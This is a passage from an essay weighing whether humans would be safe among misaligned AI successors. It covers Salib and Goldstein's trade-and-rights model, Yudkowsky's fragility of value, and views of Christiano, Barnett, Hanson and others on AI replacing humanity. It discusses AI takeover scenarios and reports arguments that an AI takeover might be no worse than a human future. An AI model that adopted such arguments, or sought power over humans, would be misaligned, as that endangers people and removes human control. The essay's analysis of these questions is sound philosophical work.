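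But values did matter. The law that authorised the removals passed the House of Representatives in 1830 by only a handful of votes, after a long campaign against it. Samuel Worcester, the missionary whose case reached the Supreme Court, later went to prison for defying Georgia. A few more congressmen who felt as he did could have defeated the law. Human nature allowed for both Worcester and President Jackson, so the Cherokee needed enough powerful people to care about them in particular.

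Hanson may be right that "shared values mattered much less" while neighbouring generations had comparable power. Two groups that can hurt each other equally have a reason to behave well, whatever they feel. The stronger group loses that reason if the weaker one can no longer hurt it, and the weaker group then depends much more on what the stronger one wants. Hanson's own explanation therefore implies that values matter more as the gap in power grows.

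The way people treat animals suggests the same thing. Dogs and pigs are about equally helpless against humans, and pigs are probably no less intelligent. Yet many dogs sleep on their owners' beds, while most pigs in rich countries live in crowded sheds until slaughter. The difference in treatment comes from what people want from each animal.

Law protects the weak because anyone who attacks them faces a much stronger group. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that this protection lasts only while most of the group, measured by power, remains committed to it. A majority could already seize a minority's property, but this doesn't happen much. Humans are probably safe among AI systems if whatever restrains the majority would restrain agents of any kind, but they may not be if the restraint comes from something particular to humans, such as empathy or conformism.

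### Law for AI systems that don't share human values

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that what restrains most people could restrain many kinds of agents, including AI systems if they had the rights to trade and own property. They assume that AI systems will be misaligned, and observe that buyers and sellers are too, since each pursues their own interests.

A treaty between humans and AI systems not to attack each other wouldn't be credible, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on a long series of small trades that courts can enforce. For example, an AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked, and then make another trade.

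In their model, an attack on a peaceful opponent gains the attacker 5,000 and leaves the victim with nothing. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. If neither attacks, they can trade, and each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking.

This sum counts a trade in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later trades would generally just mean that more of them were needed, but this is true only if both sides are very patient. If each trade counts for d times as much as the one before, where d is less than 1, an endless series of trades is worth

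3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d)

This exceeds 5,000 only if d is greater than 0.9994. With one trade a day, each side could discount the future by almost 20 percent a year and still prefer peace. With one trade a month, the limit would be about 0.7 percent a year, and few people are that patient. So trade has to be frequent, or valuable compared with what an attacker could seize.

War also remains a stable outcome in this model. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so it should attack too. If a lasting peace were worth 6,000 to each side, each should choose peace only if it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same. Rights make peace worth more, but each side still has to trust the other, which is easier if it believes the other means well.

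Salib and Goldstein see another advantage in giving AI systems rights. A system with property and plans has more to lose from punishment than one that expects its owner to shut it down anyway. They take seriously the worry that AI systems would use their wealth to gain power over humans, but think this is less likely than it seems.

They also expect humans to have something to sell for longer than many people assume. Even if AI systems could do every job better, their time might be so valuable that they would pay humans to do the less important work. Economists call this comparative advantage. Yudkowsky has objected to this kind of argument because trade can benefit both sides and still leave one of them with too little to live on. Horses could still pull carts after engines arrived, but many were slaughtered because their work no longer paid for their feed.

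The model also assumes that AI systems want things they can get by trading. If an AI wanted humans gone, or needed the land they lived on, its gains from vaccines and computing power might not make up for leaving humans alone. So law might protect living humans from AI systems with a much wider range of values than humans have, but Chalmers is right that the range has limits.

### How much one missing value could cost

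Even perfect laws would not determine what AI successors did with the rest of the universe. They could honour every contract, look after the last humans kindly, and still fill the galaxy with something pointless.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its values are inherited reliably and in detail from human ones. He would still be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and life stories he couldn't understand. But he thinks such a future would come about only if whoever shaped it wanted something of the kind, and most possible minds wouldn't.

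He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one:

- A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it forever.
- A mind that wants only feelings has the feeling of helping a friend, or of making a discovery, without any friend or discovery.
- A mind that doesn't value experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this one is possible.

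One reply is that any intelligent system would need something like boredom, because learning requires trying new things. Yudkowsky answers that such a system would need to explore only as long as exploring helped it achieve its goals. A diner who cared about nothing but good food might try every restaurant in town once and then eat at the best one every night. Humans want novelty for its own sake, which he thinks is a peculiarity of how they evolved.

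Yudkowsky also addresses people who say they would welcome any successors, however alien. He thinks they are picturing alien cities and art, which already meet human standards, rather than a galaxy of paperclips. The wish for a strange and wonderful future is also a human value, and a paperclip maximizer doesn't have it.

The fragility of value depends partly on how its ingredients combine. Suppose there are ten, each scored from 0 to 1. If a future's value is the product of the scores, a zero on any ingredient makes that future worthless. If it is the sum, losing one ingredient lowers the value by at most a tenth of the maximum. The score for consciousness should plausibly be multiplied, since without consciousness nobody could enjoy the other ingredients. Music seems more like an ingredient whose score should be added, because a future without it could still contain friendship and discovery.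 Yudkowsky's examples are good evidence that some ingredients are essential, but not that most are.

*On the fragility of values* suggests that values are fragile mainly while people are trying to define them. Once a system has a complete version of human values, adding another goal may do little harm. Suppose an AI cared 99 times as much about paperclips as about human values, and divided its resources in the same proportion. Human values would get 1 percent, which in this galaxy would be at least a billion stars. But if every extra paperclip mattered to it as much as the first, it might have no reason to divide its resources.

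A commenter on that post noted that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide, though no one is trying to maximise it. Good things might likewise appear as by-products. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander says even a paperclip maximizer would study physics to make better paperclip machines. He is less hopeful about music, because it may be an accident of how human brains work.

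Carlsmith points out that the theoretical argument for fragility also applies to humans. If a small difference in values leads to disaster once someone pursues their own values without limit, one human's values could be disastrous for another. Anyone who would rather trust a random stranger than an AI with the galaxy must think that humans agree more than they seem to, or that value is less fragile than Yudkowsky says. Extending the argument to humans gives Hanson some support, because it makes human successors look riskier too.

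### Whether AI successors could be worth as much as humans

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked when an AI that didn't share its makers' goals might still be a good successor. He separated two questions that people often confuse: whether an AI can suffer, and whether it would be good for the AI to bring about what it wants. If an AI can suffer, people should care how they treat it, but it could still be a terrible choice to run the world.

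Christiano thinks many people would welcome any AI successors because they compare AI to children, though comparing it to companies would be just as accurate. Instead of artificial children spreading through the universe and making their own strange kind of art, he suggests imagining an automated PepsiCo doing the same in pursuit of its own strange kind of profit. Few people would think a company's plans for the galaxy must be worthwhile just because people founded it. This is a problem for Hanson, because his definition of descendants might include companies.

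The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that people should bring about their own extinction if they could replace themselves with something better. He assumed that people would one day be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits they chose. If those beings would have much better lives than humans, people could greatly improve the future while giving up fairly little themselves. Nobody would have to be killed, since a generation could simply stop having children. But the argument works only if people can choose the traits, so it doesn't support replacement by whatever AI systems a company builds.

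Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has recently argued that an AI takeover would be very different from an asteroid strike that killed everyone, because AI systems could go on to build a civilisation across the galaxy with as much happiness as a human one, while the asteroid would leave nothing behind. He also compares the replacement of humans by AI to the replacement of one generation by the next, in which everyone who ran the world dies and new people take over. He agrees that human extinction would be a disaster for the people alive at the time, but he thinks a utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, has no reason to assume that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. Since evidence is lacking in both directions, he suspects that people who prefer the human future are favouring their own species.

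The comparison with generations leaves out that parents usually choose to have children and that children don't usually kill their parents. We also have better evidence about the value of a human future than about an AI one, because we know that humans have experiences and roughly how their lives go, while nobody knows whether AI systems experience anything. But Barnett is right that a utilitarian can't assume that a human future would be good. Humans keep billions of animals in miserable conditions, and a larger human civilisation might keep many more.

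Hanson thinks companies could supply consciousness cheaply. In one of the conversations Lantz paraphrases, Grace says she wouldn't like a world where nothing happened except a number growing in a ledger. Hanson proposes adding an "experience module" to every AI, and guesses that people would pay at least 5 percent more for a cook or chauffeur that had experiences. Grace doubts that anyone could add joy so easily, and thinks some customers would prefer a cook that felt nothing. Hanson also says that nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness. If so, customers couldn't check whether the AI they paid for had experiences, and companies would have little reason to supply them.

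Some people would object to replacement even if they knew that the new beings would be conscious and happier. A mother doesn't want to exchange her son for a kinder and cleverer boy, even if she values kindness as much as she should. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued more generally that people have reason to keep a particular thing they value, and not only to have as much value as possible, so they can reasonably refuse to swap it for something a little better. People who care about humanity's own continuation can object to replacing humanity for the same reason.

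Barnett replies that these arguments would sound like prejudice if they were about North Americans instead of humans. People have excused a great deal of cruelty as loyalty to their group, and a preference isn't justified just because it evolved. But a mother can love her son without harming other people's children, and people can likewise want humanity to continue without mistreating AI systems.

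Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and have hopes and dreams of their own, but he expects nearly everyone to take the human side. He doesn't think this is prejudice, because the aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept AI successors that didn't replace humans by force. On this view, people should judge a future by how the successors treated the people before them as well as by what it eventually contains.

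### Where loss begins

Anyone who wants human values to survive has to decide how broadly to describe them. Hanson gave Grace examples of increasingly abstract values, from one song to hip hop, to music, and then to anything equally difficult and expressive. It bothers him that no principle determines which level of abstraction to choose.

Hanson relates this to the way economists infer what people value from what they choose. The method works best for options close to those people have faced. Someone's music collection is good evidence of which songs they prefer, but almost no evidence of whether they would choose a galaxy with music over one with some art that nobody has invented yet. Hanson says he has no strong feelings about such distant choices.

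Grace answers that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. This doesn't tell them which rung to stop at, but they may not need to pick one. Someone can be sorry to lose a song, sorrier to lose the whole genre, and devastated if nobody ever again enjoys anything like music. A loss on the lowest rung then still counts, though less than one higher up. Almost all ancient Greek music is gone, for example, and that is a real loss even though people have written a great deal of music since.

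Some cases are clear even without a sharp line. One grain of sand isn't a heap, even though nobody can say exactly how many grains make one. Likewise, a galaxy of paperclips with nobody to enjoy anything isn't on Hanson's ladder. The ladder is a good argument against treating every change in values as a catastrophe, but not against fearing the loss of everything on it.

Hanson calls the paperclip future implausible and doesn't claim that it would be good. He fears that people will be so afraid of change that they stay in the solar system and slowly decay. He would rather have descendants who filled the nearest million galaxies, even if their values were very different from his. They may forget what people now care about, but he thinks that risk comes with having descendants, and earlier generations took it too.

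Carlsmith thinks that if human values drifted until the future was worthless by present standards, people would have reason to worry about human drift as well as AI. The danger from human drift would not make the danger from AI any less worrying.

Hanson's point could still affect what people do. Avoiding AI successors would gain less if human descendants were going to waste the future anyway, just as a cure for one illness is worth much less to a patient who will soon die of another. But this depends on how likely each outcome is, and Hanson has shown only that human values change a great deal, not that they will lead to a worthless future.

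### Paperclips, arguing machines and distant descendants

Suppose an AI turns the galaxy into paperclips. Everyone alive at the time dies unless someone can stop it, and what follows is worthless on nearly every view discussed here. Even Shiller's argument doesn't support this outcome, because it requires beings with better lives than humans have. The case is harder if the AI is conscious and feels intense pleasure at every paperclip. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would have to call this future excellent. Yudkowsky would disagree, because the AI's mind would replay a single experience forever.

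Hanson expects AI systems to go on debating Plato against Aristotle, and *Star Trek* against *Star Wars*, with real emotion. Grace says that ChatGPT can only pretend to care, and only briefly. If Hanson is right about future systems, much of what people value now would survive. If the systems feel nothing, their debates may be worth no more than recordings playing in an empty room. In either case, shared culture might not keep living humans safe. Many of the settlers who took Cherokee land shared a religion with Cherokee Christians.

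Finally, suppose that humans keep having children for another 10,000 generations. At 30 years each, that is 300,000 years, about as long as our species has existed. Unless people find ways to live almost forever, nobody alive today will meet these descendants, so their values won't affect how anyone now alive is treated. Their values could still determine whether their world is worth having, and people today might not approve of those values.

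Suppose these distant humans had come to want exactly what the arguing AI systems want, and had equally rich experiences. Someone who cared only about values and happiness would have no reason to prefer the human future, so anyone who still preferred it would care about humanity itself. If the humans had drifted further from our values than the AI systems had, and only the AI systems still cared about music or Plato, that person would have to decide how much of what they love to give up to keep the future human.
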